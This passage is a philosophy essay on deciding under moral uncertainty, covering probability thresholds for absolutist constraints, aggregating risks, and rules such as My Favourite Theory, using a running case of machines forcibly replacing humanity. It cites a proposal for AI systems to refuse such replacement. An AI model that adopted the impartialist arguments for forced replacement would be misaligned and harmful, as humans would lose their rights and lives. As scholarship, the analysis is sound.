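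Some absolutists forbid only intentional harm to innocent people, and might hope to avoid the problem because people usually know their own intentions. Huemer replies that people may not know whether the person they intend to harm is innocent, so these absolutists still have to decide how likely innocence must be before the prohibition applies.

That leaves a threshold between 0 and 1, but any particular number looks arbitrary. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney asks why an act with a 27% chance of breaking a promise should be entirely innocent if one with a 28% chance is strictly forbidden. He then tries to derive a threshold from a principle that almost everyone accepts.

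### Stochastic dominance and the possible promise

One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of choiceworthiness, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if the same coin lands tails. The tails ticket dominates because both tickets have a 50% chance of paying at least $1, but only the tails ticket can pay $2. It dominates even though it pays nothing if the coin lands heads. If only the money matters, choosing the heads ticket seems hard to justify.

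Tarsney applies this to someone who has tickets to a big game but vaguely remembers promising to help a friend, Petunia, paint her house that afternoon. The person cannot contact her. Apart from any promise, going to the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. If there was a promise, keeping it is worth +∞ and breaking it is worth −∞.

| Option | Promised | Did not promise |
|---|---|---|
| Help paint | +∞ | +5 |
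| Go to the game | −∞ | +20 |

The next table gives each option's chance of reaching at least a given level, for two different probabilities that there was a promise.

| Probability of a promise | Option | At least +5 | At least +20 | +∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Help paint | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | Go to the game | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.49 | Help paint | 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.49 | Go to the game | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 |

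The threshold of 0.5 follows from the structure of the case. At 0.50, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach each level and more likely to reach two of them, so it dominates. At 0.49, the game is slightly more likely to reach +20, so painting no longer dominates and the principle allows either choice.

The infinities only mark the top and bottom of the scale, and Tarsney gets the same threshold with +9,001 and −9,001. Because the method never averages, a tiny chance of −∞ doesn't outweigh everything else, whereas it would under expected choiceworthiness. The threshold is also the same if the uncertainty is moral, as in another version where the person is certain they agreed to help, but did so in hospital under the influence of a strong painkiller and doubts whether such a promise is binding.

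Uncertainty about the other reasons lowers the threshold. Suppose the person's team has a one-in-three chance of losing, and a loss would make going to the game worth −10. Going is then worth +20 only if there was no promise and the team wins, which has probability (2/3)(1 − *q*), where *q* is the probability of a promise. Painting dominates when *q* is at least (2/3)(1 − *q*), which means when *q* is at least 0.4.

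### Forced replacement against a shared future

The same reasoning applies to someone with credence *p* in an absolutist version of the rights view and the rest in aggregative impartialism. Suppose respecting humanity's rights is highly choiceworthy if people have such rights.

| Option | Rights view is correct (*p*) | Impartialism is correct (1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared future | +∞ | 99 |
| Forced replacement | −∞ | 100 |

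The shared future is certain to reach at least 99. It has a probability *p* of reaching at least 100, while forced replacement has a probability of 1 − *p*. The shared future therefore stochastically dominates forced replacement once *p* reaches 0.5. Below that, stochastic dominance neither requires force nor rules it out.

The size of the impartialist's loss does not affect the threshold. The human future scores only 10 on impartialism, but it also dominates forced replacement once *p* reaches 0.5. For the same reason, very large futures cannot outweigh this prohibition. The threshold is lower if force might fail. With a one-in-three chance that war would ruin the resources, it would fall to 0.4, as in the promise case. If force had only a 10% chance of reaching 100, the threshold would be about 0.09.

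The result depends heavily on the score of +∞ for respecting rights. If respecting them is neutral, with a score of 0, the shared future scores at most 99. Forced replacement still has a 1 − *p* chance of scoring 100, so the shared future dominates only if *p* is 1. Even someone 99% sure that force would be an atrocity could use it without choosing a dominated option.

A high score makes more sense for keeping a promise, which a person does for someone else, than for leaving people alone. Most of us respect our neighbours' right to life all day without doing anything especially choiceworthy. Tarsney's model gives the top score to every act that an absolute duty requires, which would include refraining from force, but the rights view in the four futures holds only that sharing is permissible. To get a threshold of 0.5, a defender of the rights view must add that respecting rights, if they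 exist, is at least as choiceworthy as forced replacement would be if impartialism were correct. This still compares theories, but it requires only ranking the two acts, not measuring them in a common unit.

An impartialist could also treat bringing about the best future as an absolute duty. Forced replacement would then score +∞ on impartialism, and sharing would score −∞. Whichever theory has more than half of the person's credence would determine the choice, so someone with a credence of 0.51 in impartialism would have to use force.

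### Whether killing needs a stricter threshold

A probability threshold of 0.5 may be reasonable for white lies, but it seems far too lax for killing. Tarsney gives the example of a judge who thinks there is a 49% chance that a sentence would punish an innocent person. Surely the judge should not ignore the constraint just because the chance is below 50%.

Tarsney answers that rational choice may require more than avoiding dominated options, so people who believe in constraints can argue for stricter thresholds on other grounds. The result would still set a minimum. It resembles probabiliorism, a position in Catholic moral theology that allows someone to take a moral risk only if the act is more likely to be permissible than not.

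He also suggests that consequentialist reasoning can take over below the threshold, and that the results can then be no worse than those of one's favourite form of consequentialism. This offers little reassurance here, because aggregative impartialism is the theory that recommends force.

Tarsney admits that the objection remains serious. If a prohibition should matter more when a violation is more likely or more serious, it is natural to multiply probability by seriousness, as expected choiceworthiness does. Lazar's *In dubious battle* (2018) takes this approach. Lazar considers a threshold for killing modelled on the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt, finds that it faces insurmountable obstacles, and thinks decision theory offers deontologists more than such a threshold does.

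### How background uncertainty lowers the threshold

Stochastic dominance can become much stricter without any extra principle. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) considers people who care about the total value in the world but don't know how much of it exists independently of their choice. For them, an option's payoff is what it contributes plus this unknown background value.

Suppose a gamble has a 50% chance of saving two lives and a 50% chance of causing one death, and no constraint applies. By itself, the gamble doesn't dominate doing nothing, because doing nothing is certain to avoid a loss. This can change if we are very uncertain about the background, meaning the value in the world that the choice doesn't affect. For any given total value, the gamble lifts the world to that total if it succeeds and the background was up to two lives short. It drops the world below that total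 if it fails and the background was less than one life above it. If nearby background amounts are about equally likely, the first outcome is more likely than the second, because two lives is a wider range than one. If this holds for every total, the gamble dominates doing nothing.

An option with a higher expected value than another will dominate it if the background probabilities are spread widely enough and don't fall away too steeply, even at the extremes. In Tarsney's illustration, the background value has a 95% chance of lying within 500 lives of its average. An act with a 50% chance of causing one death then dominates doing nothing if its chance of saving two lives is above about 25.2%. The act has a higher expected value than doing nothing if that chance is above 25%, so the two standards set nearly the same threshold.

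In a note to *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney infers from this that an act can be prohibited above some probability that it violates a constraint, as long as violating the constraint is bad, even if respecting it is merely neutral. This threshold can be arbitrarily close to zero, and it depends on how much is lost by choosing the safe option and how serious the violation is.

The four futures show how large the effect can be. Suppose that forced replacement scores −∞ on the rights view, that the alternatives score 0, and that the background has the same shape as in Tarsney's illustration but is measured in impartialist points. For a background with scale *s*, the shared future dominates forced replacement when

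*p*/(1 − *p*) ≥ e^(99/*s*) × (e^(1/*s*) − 1).

A 95% range of 500 points either side of the average corresponds to an *s* of about 167.

| Background range (95%) | Credence at which the shared future dominates | Credence at which the human future dominates |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | Only at certainty | Only at certainty |
| ±500 points | 1.1% | 43% |
| ±5,000 points | 0.06% | 5.3% |

Force scores only one point more than the shared future, a difference that rarely determines whether an option reaches a given total. An impartialist loses 90 points by choosing the human future, so that choice requires more credence in the prohibition.

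These figures assume that the background counts on both theories. But if morality consists only of prohibitions, as the strictest rights views hold, happiness in distant galaxies adds nothing to an option's choiceworthiness. The shared future then scores exactly 0 on the rights view, and forced replacement remains more likely to reach very high totals. Tarsney doesn't argue that background uncertainty is appropriate for deontologists, and it probably isn't for someone who believes only in side constraints.

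A wide background can also favour forced replacement. If the penalty for force is finite and too small to make the shared future better in expectation, forced replacement will eventually dominate sharing as the background widens. Stochastic dominance resists tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs better than expected choiceworthiness does, but a wider background weakens this resistance.

### Two skiers

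A threshold must also work when there are several risks at once. The best-known case comes from Frank Jackson and Michael Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). Two skiers are heading down different slopes, and each will set off an avalanche that will kill a separate group of ten people. A bystander with a rifle can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. The bystander believes that one should kill deliberate attackers to save their victims but must never kill someone who is a threat by accident. The bystander can't tell whether either skier knows about the danger.

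Suppose shooting someone is forbidden if the chance that they are innocent is above 10%, and each of two skiers independently has a 9% chance of being innocent. Each shot is permissible on its own. But the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.91², or about 17%, so shooting both seems to be forbidden. It is odd for two acts to be impermissible together if each is permissible whether or not one does the other. Philosophers call this the agglomeration problem.

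One response is to set a threshold for each possible victim instead of for each act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch defend this view. On this view, the bystander may shoot both skiers because neither has more than a 9% chance of suffering a wrong. But risks to the same person can still add up, and Huemer argues that the view has terrible results when chance selects the victims.

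In his example, a soldier can end a just war in any of three ways, each of which would save many more lives than it took. The soldier can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian; bomb a building with 500 people inside, with a 10% chance that all of them are innocent; or have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. If an act is forbidden only when some innocent person has more than a 10% chance of being killed by it, only shooting the brother is forbidden. By the same reasoning, a lottery that selected a tenth of humanity and gave their land to machines would not violate anyone's rights until the draw.

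Another response is to keep a running total of risk, so that an act is impermissible if it pushes the total over the threshold. Huemer objects that this would make criminal trials impossible in a large society. Even if each defendant had only a tiny chance of being innocent, millions of convictions would almost certainly punish some innocent people. If each person had a separate total, jurors on the same jury might need different amounts of evidence because some had convicted people in earlier trials.

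Tarsney prefers to judge each choice separately. He argues that deontologists already refuse to commit one violation now to prevent themselves from committing several later, so they should not add up violations across choices. On his view, which he calls Minimalism, a combination of acts has no risk threshold of its own, so if each shot is permissible, shooting both skiers is too.

The bystander might be able to hit both skiers with one bullet. Tarsney thinks this would still be two choices, because the bystander could also have shot either skier alone. He compares it to a machine with four buttons, where one sends a friend a white lie, another steals $1,000 from a company for charity, a third does both and the last does neither. Someone who presses one button has still decided both whether to lie and whether to steal.

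But if the bystander can only shoot both skiers or neither, there is just one choice, and its 17% risk is too high. So shooting both with one bullet is permissible only if the bystander could have used two. Tarsney concedes that this is extremely counterintuitive. He accepts it because he thinks every absolutist must make some equally strange distinction, and he argues for this claim.

### From small risks to certain killing

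Tarsney's argument is a sorites, a series of small steps from a claim that seems obviously true to one that an absolutist must reject:

1. Someone may take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten others for certain.
2. If so, a thousand people acting separately may each take such a risk to save different groups of ten.
3. If so, one person may take all thousand risks over a lifetime.
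4. If so, that person may take them all at once. (Tarsney imagines an alien with a thousand fingers pressing a thousand buttons.)
5. If so, the alien may press a master button that does the work of all the others.
6. If so, the alien may press the master button even if the separate buttons don't exist.
7. If so, the alien may press it even if the risks are linked in such a way that exactly ten innocent people will die.
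8. If so, the alien may press it even after learning who those ten people are.

The conclusion is that someone may knowingly kill ten identified innocent people to save 10,000. Defenders of milder constraints may agree, since they already allow that saving enough lives can justify a killing. Absolutists have to reject one of the steps. Rejecting the first leads back to paralysis, and rejecting the third means that someone who has used up a lifetime allowance of risk is forbidden to take a risk that everyone else may take. Tarsney thinks the least bad place to stop is the sixth step, where Minimalism stops.

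He considers rejecting the seventh step extremely implausible. When the risks are independent, the chance that at least one innocent person will die is already about 99.996%, and the expected number of deaths is ten. Linking the risks only removes the uncertainty about how many people will die.

The eighth step is easier to resist than Tarsney allows. Some contractualists judge a policy by the prospects it gives each person in advance. Until the alien knows the victims' names, each of the thousand people faces a 1% risk. Once it knows them, ten people face certain death and have a much stronger objection. Tarsney would reply that the alien could then avoid the prohibition by refusing to learn the names. Believers in constraints could forbid such deliberate ignorance, but they would still have to explain why killing ten people is acceptable when nobody can find out who they are.

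### Gradual displacement

Adding up risks matters for replacement because machines might displace humans in many small steps. Suppose a government transfers land to companies run by artificial minds in a hundred stages. Each stage requires the owners' consent, but has an independent 1% chance of driving out someone who never really agreed. Every stage is far below a threshold of 0.5, or even 0.05. But the chance that the whole programme will violate at least one person's rights is

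1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

The total passes 0.5 at the 69th stage, so a threshold of 0.5 would forbid the programme if the government had to accept or reject it as a whole. But if the government could stop after any stage, Minimalism would assess each stage separately and permit them all. A planner could then avoid the prohibition by dividing the programme into enough parts. It seems backwards that more opportunities to stop should make it easier to justify completing the programme.

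A threshold applied to each person's risk would also permit the programme if every stage affected different people, since nobody would face more than a 1% risk. If the same family had to survive all hundred stages, its total risk would be 63%, and the threshold would forbid the programme.

The risk adds up in this way only if the stages are independent. That is a reasonable assumption for factual doubts, such as whether a particular owner signed freely, but not for doubt about whether people have the relevant rights at all, because the rights view is either correct at every stage or incorrect at every stage. Suppose someone has 1% credence in a view on which each of the hundred stages is a violation. The chance that the programme violates anyone's rights is then 1%, although it would violate them a hundred times if that view were correct. The expected number of violations is one in both cases,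 but a rule based only on the chance of at least one violation would put the risk at 63% when the stages are independent and 1% when they all depend on the same view.

The two kinds of doubt can also combine. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in the rights view, who thinks each stage has a 1% chance of violating rights if that view is correct, should put the chance of at least one violation across all the stages at about 6%.

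Governments cannot avoid accumulated risk altogether. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, any large criminal justice system will eventually imprison innocent people, and any polluting technology will probably harm someone who didn't consent. Sven Ove Hansson proposes that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. His proposal explains what might be wrong with gradual displacement better than a numerical threshold does. Drivers endanger one another, but nearly everyone benefits from having roads. People who lose their land to machines get no such benefit unless they share in what the machines produce.

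### Attempts to rescue absolutism from risk

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes rounding expected violations instead of probabilities. Suppose each killing has a weight of −1 and an agent rounds to the nearest tenth. A 1% risk of killing one person has an expected weight of −0.01, which rounds to zero, so ordinary benefits can justify it. A 1% risk of killing a thousand people has an expected weight of −10, which no benefit can outweigh if a safe alternative exists. This partly answers the objection about seriousness, because the acceptable probability falls as the number of victims rises.

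Barrington designed the rule for AI systems, partly to stop them from replacing humans with beings that turn resources into well-being more efficiently. A system that follows the rule could believe that the replacement would be an improvement and still refuse to carry it out. Barrington adds that moral uncertainty might favour some absolute constraints even for people fairly confident that absolutism is false, if a violation would be very serious and the benefit relatively slight. Forced replacement fits this description when the alternative is sharing, because it gains only one point.

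Rounding doesn't solve the agglomeration problem. If each displacement violates a right with a weight of −1, the expected weight of each stage rounds to zero, but the whole programme has an expected weight of −1. Barrington suggests rounding more finely once an agent has already taken some risks, but this raises the same problem as Huemer's jurors, whose standards of proof depend on their past.

Under this rule, an agent who doesn't know some fact may also have to do something that would be wrong if the agent knew it, whatever it was. In Barrington's example, Ronnie aims a revolver at Amber, knowing that one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If it is the first chamber, pulling the trigger will kill her, but not pulling it will let many other people die. If it is any other chamber, pulling the trigger will only frighten her. Ronnie should not pull it if he knows that the first chamber is loaded,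 because he would certainly kill her, or if he knows that it is empty, because he would frighten her for nothing. But when he doesn't know, the 1% risk of killing her rounds to zero, and he should pull it. Barrington accepts this result and argues that it makes sense by an absolutist's own standards.

Lee-Stronach asks which kinds of absolutism can handle risk. He proves that a fixed limit on how risky an act may be, whatever the alternatives, cannot meet four reasonable conditions together: giving a verdict on every act, allowing some risks, forbidding some acts that are not certain to violate a constraint, and treating a series of acts in the same way as a single act with the same risks. An absolutist who compares the available options can meet all four, for example by ranking the options lexicographically, with the least expected wrongdoing first. This avoids paralysis, because some option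 is always the least wrong, but it also means that no benefit can justify even the slightest extra risk of wrongdoing.

The less extreme alternative is to cap how much the benefits of wrongdoing can count, as in the version of absolutism that allows small risks. *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* likewise argues that absolutists can answer their critics with orthodox expected utility theory. Impartialists reject such a cap, so it needs a justification.

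Lee-Stronach's defence is that the value of doing good can depend on not doing certain kinds of wrong. If a society secures its happiness by torturing a child, that happiness does little or nothing to justify the torture. A believer in rights could say the same about a civilisation of blissful machines built on land whose owners had been killed to make room for it. An impartialist will answer that the machines' happiness is just as real to them however they came to exist, especially if they had no part in the killing. Both can be right, since the machines' lives could be good without justifying the killing. But aggregative impartialism counts the good lives an act produces in the act's favour, so this defence will persuade someone who is unsure between the two theories only to the extent that they already believe in constraints.

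## Following one theory, counting permissible verdicts and combining in stages

Someone who distrusts penalties, scores and thresholds can act on the moral theory they find most plausible instead of combining several. Gustafsson (2022) observes in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that many people already do this. They call themselves Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians and try to follow that theory, even if they aren't certain of it.

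### Acting on the likeliest theory

Under My Favourite Theory, a person may choose an option if and only if it is permissible according to a theory in which they have at least as much credence as in any other. Someone with credences of 0.60 in aggregative impartialism, 0.25 in the rights view and 0.15 in the special-obligations view should therefore choose forced replacement. If the rights view were the most likely of the three, they could choose any future except forced replacement. They would then be free to share the Earth's resources or keep them, as the rights view allows but expected choiceworthiness did not. But if another theory became even slightly more credible than the rights view, the rights view's prohibition on forced replacement would lose all its influence.

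Gustafsson and Torpman (2014), in *In defence of my favourite theory*, argue that My Favourite Theory leads to consistent choices over time and doesn't require comparing the stakes on different theories. Critics reply that the stakes matter. Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?*, imagines someone who is 51% confident that having an abortion would be slightly better than not having one, and 49% confident that it would be monstrous. Under My Favourite Theory, the difference between "slightly" and "monstrous" doesn't affect what this person should do. Ord and MacAskill (2020) likewise argue that people should consider both how probable a theory is and how much is at stake on it.

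Gustafsson answers that the objection assumes a common unit, and that moral theories rarely include a way to compare their values with those of other theories. This is a fair reply for forced replacement, where nobody knows how much impartial value would outweigh a violation of rights. But it doesn't help with Susan's vial of medicine. There the stakes are easy to compare, because both views she considers count Anne's welfare the same way and differ only about the chimpanzee's. Under My Favourite Theory, it would still be permissible for her to give the whole vial to either patient but wrong to split it.

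The rule's verdict also depends on how people divide up theories. Suppose the 0.60 credence in impartialism is split into 0.20 for each of three versions, which differ in how much extra weight they give to the worst off. The rights view, at 0.25, is now the most likely single theory, so forced replacement is impermissible. Gustafsson and Torpman propose treating two theories as versions of one only if the person is certain never to face a choice in which they give different prescriptions. The three versions would then probably count as separate theories.

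MacAskill objected to My Favourite Theory by describing someone who is almost certain that benefits to worse-off people matter more, but who splits that belief among so many exact formulas that plain utilitarianism is the likeliest single theory. It seems wrong that this person should follow utilitarianism when all the formulas agree on something else. Gustafsson replies that if the formulas belong together, there must be a principled way to group theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it. He adds that a theory containing an arbitrary number may deserve less credence anyway. His reply shows that the objection isn't fatal, but until someone finds the grouping principle, a person who is 60% confident in some form of impartialism can't tell whether My Favourite Theory requires force or forbids it.

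### Counting permissions

Under My Favourite Option, a person should choose the option most likely to be permissible. This avoids the grouping problem because it adds up credence for each option instead of for each theory. In the last example, all three versions of impartialism permit forced replacement, so its total is 0.60 however finely impartialism is divided.

Suppose only forced replacement and the shared future are available, and the person takes three theories seriously. The impartial theory scores the options as before. A pluralist theory counts welfare the same way but also values human traditions and subtracts 40 points for their violent destruction. The rights view permits only the shared future.

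| Theory | Credence | Forced replacement | Shared future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 0.55 | 100 | 99 |
| Pluralist | 0.20 | 60 | 99 |
| Rights | 0.25 | Impermissible | Permissible |

If a theory that scores options permits only the best one, forced replacement has a 0.55 chance of being permissible and the shared future has 0.45. My Favourite Option therefore picks forced replacement, and so does My Favourite Theory. Neither rule takes into account that the impartial theory favours force by one point while the pluralist theory opposes it by 39.

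Sepielli (2010) objects in *'Along an imperfectly-lighted path'* that choosing the act most likely to be right ignores how bad a mistake could be. Tarsney points out that nobody would accept such a rule for factual uncertainty. If someone may have poisoned your coffee, under the rule you should drink it when the chance of poison is 0.49 and leave it when the chance is 0.51. People who count permissions therefore have to treat moral uncertainty very differently from factual uncertainty, and Tarsney thinks they have given little reason to do so.

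Counting permissions also puts compromises at a disadvantage. When all four futures are available, the shared future is permissible only on the rights view, because it is second best on the other two theories. The human future is permissible on the rights view and best on the special-obligations view. The shared future can therefore never have a higher total than the human future, even if it is nearly perfect on both theories that rank it second.

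The rule can also lead to circular choices, as it would for Jason if he compared his three job applicants two at a time. Gustafsson notes that this exposes people to a moral version of a money pump, a series of exchanges that each look like an improvement but together leave them worse off.

### Combining theories that share a scale first

Tarsney's staged method keeps the scores where they are available. The person first groups theories that can be combined by the same method, combines each group by that method, and then treats each group as a single theory in a final count. He recommends stopping at two stages, because with more stages the person would have to decide more or less arbitrarily which groups to merge first. His guiding idea is that people should use all the relevant information their theories provide, and should not invent any they lack.

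In the example, the impartial and pluralist theories agree about the value of welfare, so they share a unit and the person can average them. Weighted by credence, their combined scores are:

- Forced replacement: 0.55 × 100 + 0.20 × 60 = 67
- Shared future: 0.55 × 99 + 0.20 × 99 = 74.25

The combined bloc, with a credence of 0.75, favours sharing, and the rights view requires it, so the shared future wins the final count by 1 to 0. The most likely theory still favours force, but too weakly to outweigh the pluralist theory's much stronger objection.

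Tarsney's own example has the same structure. A runaway truck is about to kill five people, and Betty can save them only by destroying it, which would also kill its innocent driver, Carl, and destroy a load of priceless art. Betty has a credence of 0.3 in a view on which only pleasure matters, which favours destroying the truck by 70 points. She has the same credence in a view on which beauty matters too, which opposes it by 130 points. The rest of her credence is in two views that only permit or forbid, with 0.25 in one that requires her to kill Carl and 0.15 in one that prohibits it. If she counts permissions, she should destroy the truck, by 0.55 to 0.45. If she combines the first two views before counting, she should not, by 0.75 to 0.25.

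Staging doesn't always help the rights view. Suppose the pluralist theory subtracts only 3 points for the lost traditions and so scores forced replacement at 97. It still favours sharing when taken alone, but the bloc's scores are now 0.55 × 100 + 0.20 × 97 = 74.4 for force and 74.25 for sharing, so the whole bloc supports force. Forced replacement wins by 0.75 to 0.25, a larger margin than when each theory counted separately.

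A united impartial bloc with more than half of a person's credence will always outvote the rights view, even if it only slightly favours force. Because Tarsney declines to invent magnitudes for a theory that only permits and forbids, the final count ignores how strongly each side prefers an option, as My Favourite Option does. The person therefore can't use their knowledge that an impartialist would lose almost nothing by sharing. With all four futures available, the equal-variance method used that fact to let a credence of just over 1% in the rights view block force, whereas the staged method requires at least half.

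### Sequences that are worse on every theory

Tarsney's main objection to counting permissions concerns a series of choices. A person is equally confident in three theories, A, B and C, and faces three choices, each between two options. In each choice, two theories favour one option by one point, and the remaining theory favours the other by ten.

| Choice | Value of the majority option on A, B and C | Value of the other option on A, B and C |
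|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 10 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 1 | 10, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 10, 0 |
| Total | 2, 2, 2 | 10, 10, 10 |

The majority option is always the one most likely to be permissible, so someone who counts permissible verdicts must choose it every time. They end up with 2 points on each theory when they could have had 10. This objection doesn't require a common unit of value across theories, because it compares the two totals only within each theory. It does assume that value adds up across choices on all three theories.

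The staged method avoids this result if the three theories share a scale and the person keeps the same exchange rate between them throughout. My Favourite Theory also avoids it, because someone who always followed theory A would get 12 points on A, the most that theory allows.

But Gustafsson, who once defended My Favourite Theory partly because it made people consistent, found that it fails in a similar way when credences change. Suppose someone is equally confident in A and B and is about to read a paper that will raise their credence in one of them to 0.6, but they don't know which one. After reading it, they must choose between a bold option and a cautious one. The bold option is worth 5 on the theory the paper supports and 1 on the other, while the cautious option is worth 4 on both. My Favourite Theory requires the bold option whichever theory the paper supports.

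If A is true, there is a 0.6 chance that the paper will support A. The expected value of the bold plan on theory A is therefore 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, compared with 4 for the cautious plan. The figures for B are the same. So even before reading the paper, the person is certain that the plan they are going to follow has the worse prospects, whichever theory is true.

It is odd that the content of the paper affects the stakes of the choice, so Gustafsson gives another version in which a separate chance event determines them. My Favourite Theory again does worse on both theories, by 5.3 to 6. He shows that My Favourite Option, the Borda rule and equal variance also fail when applied only to the options available at the time. With two options, each of these methods follows the theory with more credence. The staged method would do the same if A and B had no common unit.

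Gustafsson rejects one way the cautious plan could be defended, which is to say that the person should settle on it at the start and stick to it. He argues that this would mean ignoring new moral evidence, and that nothing makes the starting point more authoritative than any later moment. Expected choiceworthiness avoids the problem as long as the person never changes the rate of exchange between theories. Gustafsson thinks any such rate is arbitrary, but suggests it may still be the best approach available. By this reasoning, someone who can't justify a particular weight for the prohibition on force would do better to pick one and keep it than to use none.

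The argument has less force against a pure rights view. Gustafsson assumes that every theory in his examples measures value, so a plan can have better or worse prospects on each theory. A view that only sorts acts into permissible and impermissible has no such measure, so one plan can't have a lower expected value than another on that view. An impartialist who also gives some credence to a milder view of rights, one that does measure value, has more reason to worry about the argument.

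### Changing one's mind under a staged method

Staged methods violate Updating Consistency, the principle MacAskill and colleagues used to defend the Borda rule. MacAskill raised this objection himself. For example, suppose someone has a credence of 0.40 in the impartial theory, 0.15 in the pluralist theory and 0.45 in the rights view, and the pluralist theory scores forced replacement at 98. The combined bloc scores are 54.7 for force and 54.45 for sharing, so the bloc supports force and wins the final count by 0.55 to 0.45.

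The person then reads a convincing refutation of pluralism and gives it up, raising the other two credences in proportion. The impartial theory now has a credence of about 0.47 and the rights view about 0.53, so the person switches from force to sharing, even though the abandoned theory itself favoured sharing by a point. Its credence had helped give the bloc a majority, and the bloc's verdict was force.

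Tarsney replies that other methods have the same fault once the person is also uncertain about facts. Suppose the person is not a pluralist, but has a credence of 0.55 in the impartial theory and is unsure whether a war would destroy valuable resources. On that theory, forced replacement scores 100 if the war wouldn't destroy them and 98 if it would. If the person gives a probability of 0.40 to the theory being true and the resources surviving, and 0.15 to the theory being true and the resources being destroyed, the arithmetic is the same as before. My Favourite Option, the Borda rule and equal variance all recommend force. If the person then rules out the harmful war and adjusts the other credences in proportion, all three recommend sharing, even though ruling it out counts in favour of force.

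The example requires a fact about war to bear on whether impartialism is true, since the person's credence in impartialism drops from 0.55 to about 0.47. Tarsney concedes that such a connection would be unusual. His example of the option worth minus a billion shows that equal variance can violate the principle through moral uncertainty alone. He thinks a method could satisfy the principle completely only if it took a single average over every combination of fact and theory, and compared theories in a way that doesn't depend on how widely their scores spread. That would require a natural common unit for all moral theories, including those that only rank options or forbid them. He finds this very implausible, so he doesn't count the violation as a special reason to reject staging. I think he shows that rival methods have the same fault, but that doesn't make it harmless.

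### Whether to hedge at all

Externalists would reject all these methods, since they think people should do what is in fact right. Harman (2015), in *The irrelevance of moral uncertainty*, considers someone who thinks an act is morally required, though not very important, but gives a small credence to a view on which it is deeply wrong. Harman argues that if the act really is required, the person should do it despite the risk. On her position, whether someone should force replacement depends on which view is correct, even if they are 99% sure of the wrong one. Nobody should use force if the rights view is correct, but people should use it if impartialism is correct and force would produce the most value.

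Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, discusses a case Harman uses to argue that hedging would turn moral ignorance into an excuse. Max works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people to protect its finances. Harman thinks Max is plainly to blame. She could say the same of a conqueror who wiped out humanity out of sincere devotion to total welfare.

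Tarsney replies that a person might choose rationally, given what they have reason to believe, and still deserve blame. The argument also requires readers to imagine Max having good reasons for his belief, and Tarsney thinks the belief is too obviously false for them to really do so. He prefers a case from the philosopher Samuel Kerstein. Colonel Mikavitch knows where several families are hiding from a genocidal army, and expects to reveal it under torture if the army captures her. She concludes that Kant's moral principle permits her to take her own life to protect them. If she has made a subtle mistake and the principle forbids it, her sincere belief does seem to reduce her blame.

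Brian Weatherson compares moral uncertainty with uncertainty about one's own good. In his example, Bob's colleague believes that only love and the appreciation of beauty make a life go well. Bob doubts this but can't rule it out. He would lose nothing by visiting an art gallery on his way home, but the art wouldn't move him, so he doesn't go. Weatherson sees nothing irrational in this. Tarsney suspects that readers agree only because they find the colleague's view so implausible. Someone unsure whether a good life consists of pleasant moments or of satisfaction with one's life as a whole could sensibly give up a little pleasure for an experience they would remember more fondly.

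Tarsney also reports Andrew Sepielli's reply to Weatherson's charge that hedging is a kind of fetishism. A diner who suspects that animals matter morally can avoid steak out of concern for the cow, without thinking about rightness as such. Similarly, someone with a modest credence in the rights view can refrain from using force out of concern for the people who would lose their homes.

Hedden asks why anyone needs a sense of "ought" that depends on moral beliefs. There are good reasons to want one that depends on factual beliefs. Someone who gives a friend pills from a painkiller bottle may have no way of knowing that it contains rat poison. That person still needs guidance about what to do, and isn't to blame for the result. Hedden doubts that these reasons carry over to morality. If people can discover basic moral truths by reflection alone, those truths are within everyone's reach. And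 even if moral ignorance sometimes excuses an act, it doesn't follow that there is a sense in which the person ought to have done it. A brutal childhood can partly excuse a violent act, although there is no sense in which the person ought to have committed it.

His point about excuses is a good reply to those who defend hedging by appealing to blame. His point about reflection is less convincing, because people can also work out the digits of π by reflection, yet still be reasonably unsure of them.

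Hedden also doubts that anyone could develop a workable theory of hedging. His example is a policy that would raise the population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness. Total utilitarianism favours the policy and average utilitarianism opposes it. If one unit of average happiness counts the same as one unit of total happiness, someone who maximizes expected choiceworthiness must support the policy unless they are more than 99.99999999% sure that the average view is correct. Any other exchange rate seems arbitrary to him. This is a serious problem for expected choiceworthiness, but it doesn't show that people should ignore their moral uncertainty when the rate is clear, as it is for Susan.

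### The victim's claim and the killer's credences

Believers in rights have a further objection to hedging, since under most methods a person can make forced replacement acceptable by becoming confident enough in impartialism. Hedden notes that, on a non-consequentialist theory, what an agent objectively ought to do may depend on whether an act would in fact kill an innocent person, whatever the agent believes about it. The victim's claim not to be killed seems just as independent of the killer's moral credences. Similarly, a family's right to its land surely doesn't weaken because someone who wants the land becomes more convinced of utilitarianism.

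Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, partly agrees. He thinks it would be absurd to excuse a Nazi for being very confident in Nazi morality, so the rules for hedging should refer to what he calls epistemic probabilities rather than to a person's own confidence. Someone who says a bridge will probably collapse is talking about the bridge, not their own state of mind, and can be wrong however sure they are. Sepielli thinks claims about the probability of a moral theory work the same way. A theory's simplicity, for example, might raise its probability without proving it. The weight given to impartialism would then depend on the real strength of the case for it, however fervently the conqueror believed it.

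Sepielli admits it is hard to say what these probabilities depend on. A coin's chance of landing heads depends on leaving out facts that nobody can yet know, but if reflection can reveal every moral truth, it isn't clear which truths to leave out. He suggests that some moral knowledge may be harder to get than the rest.
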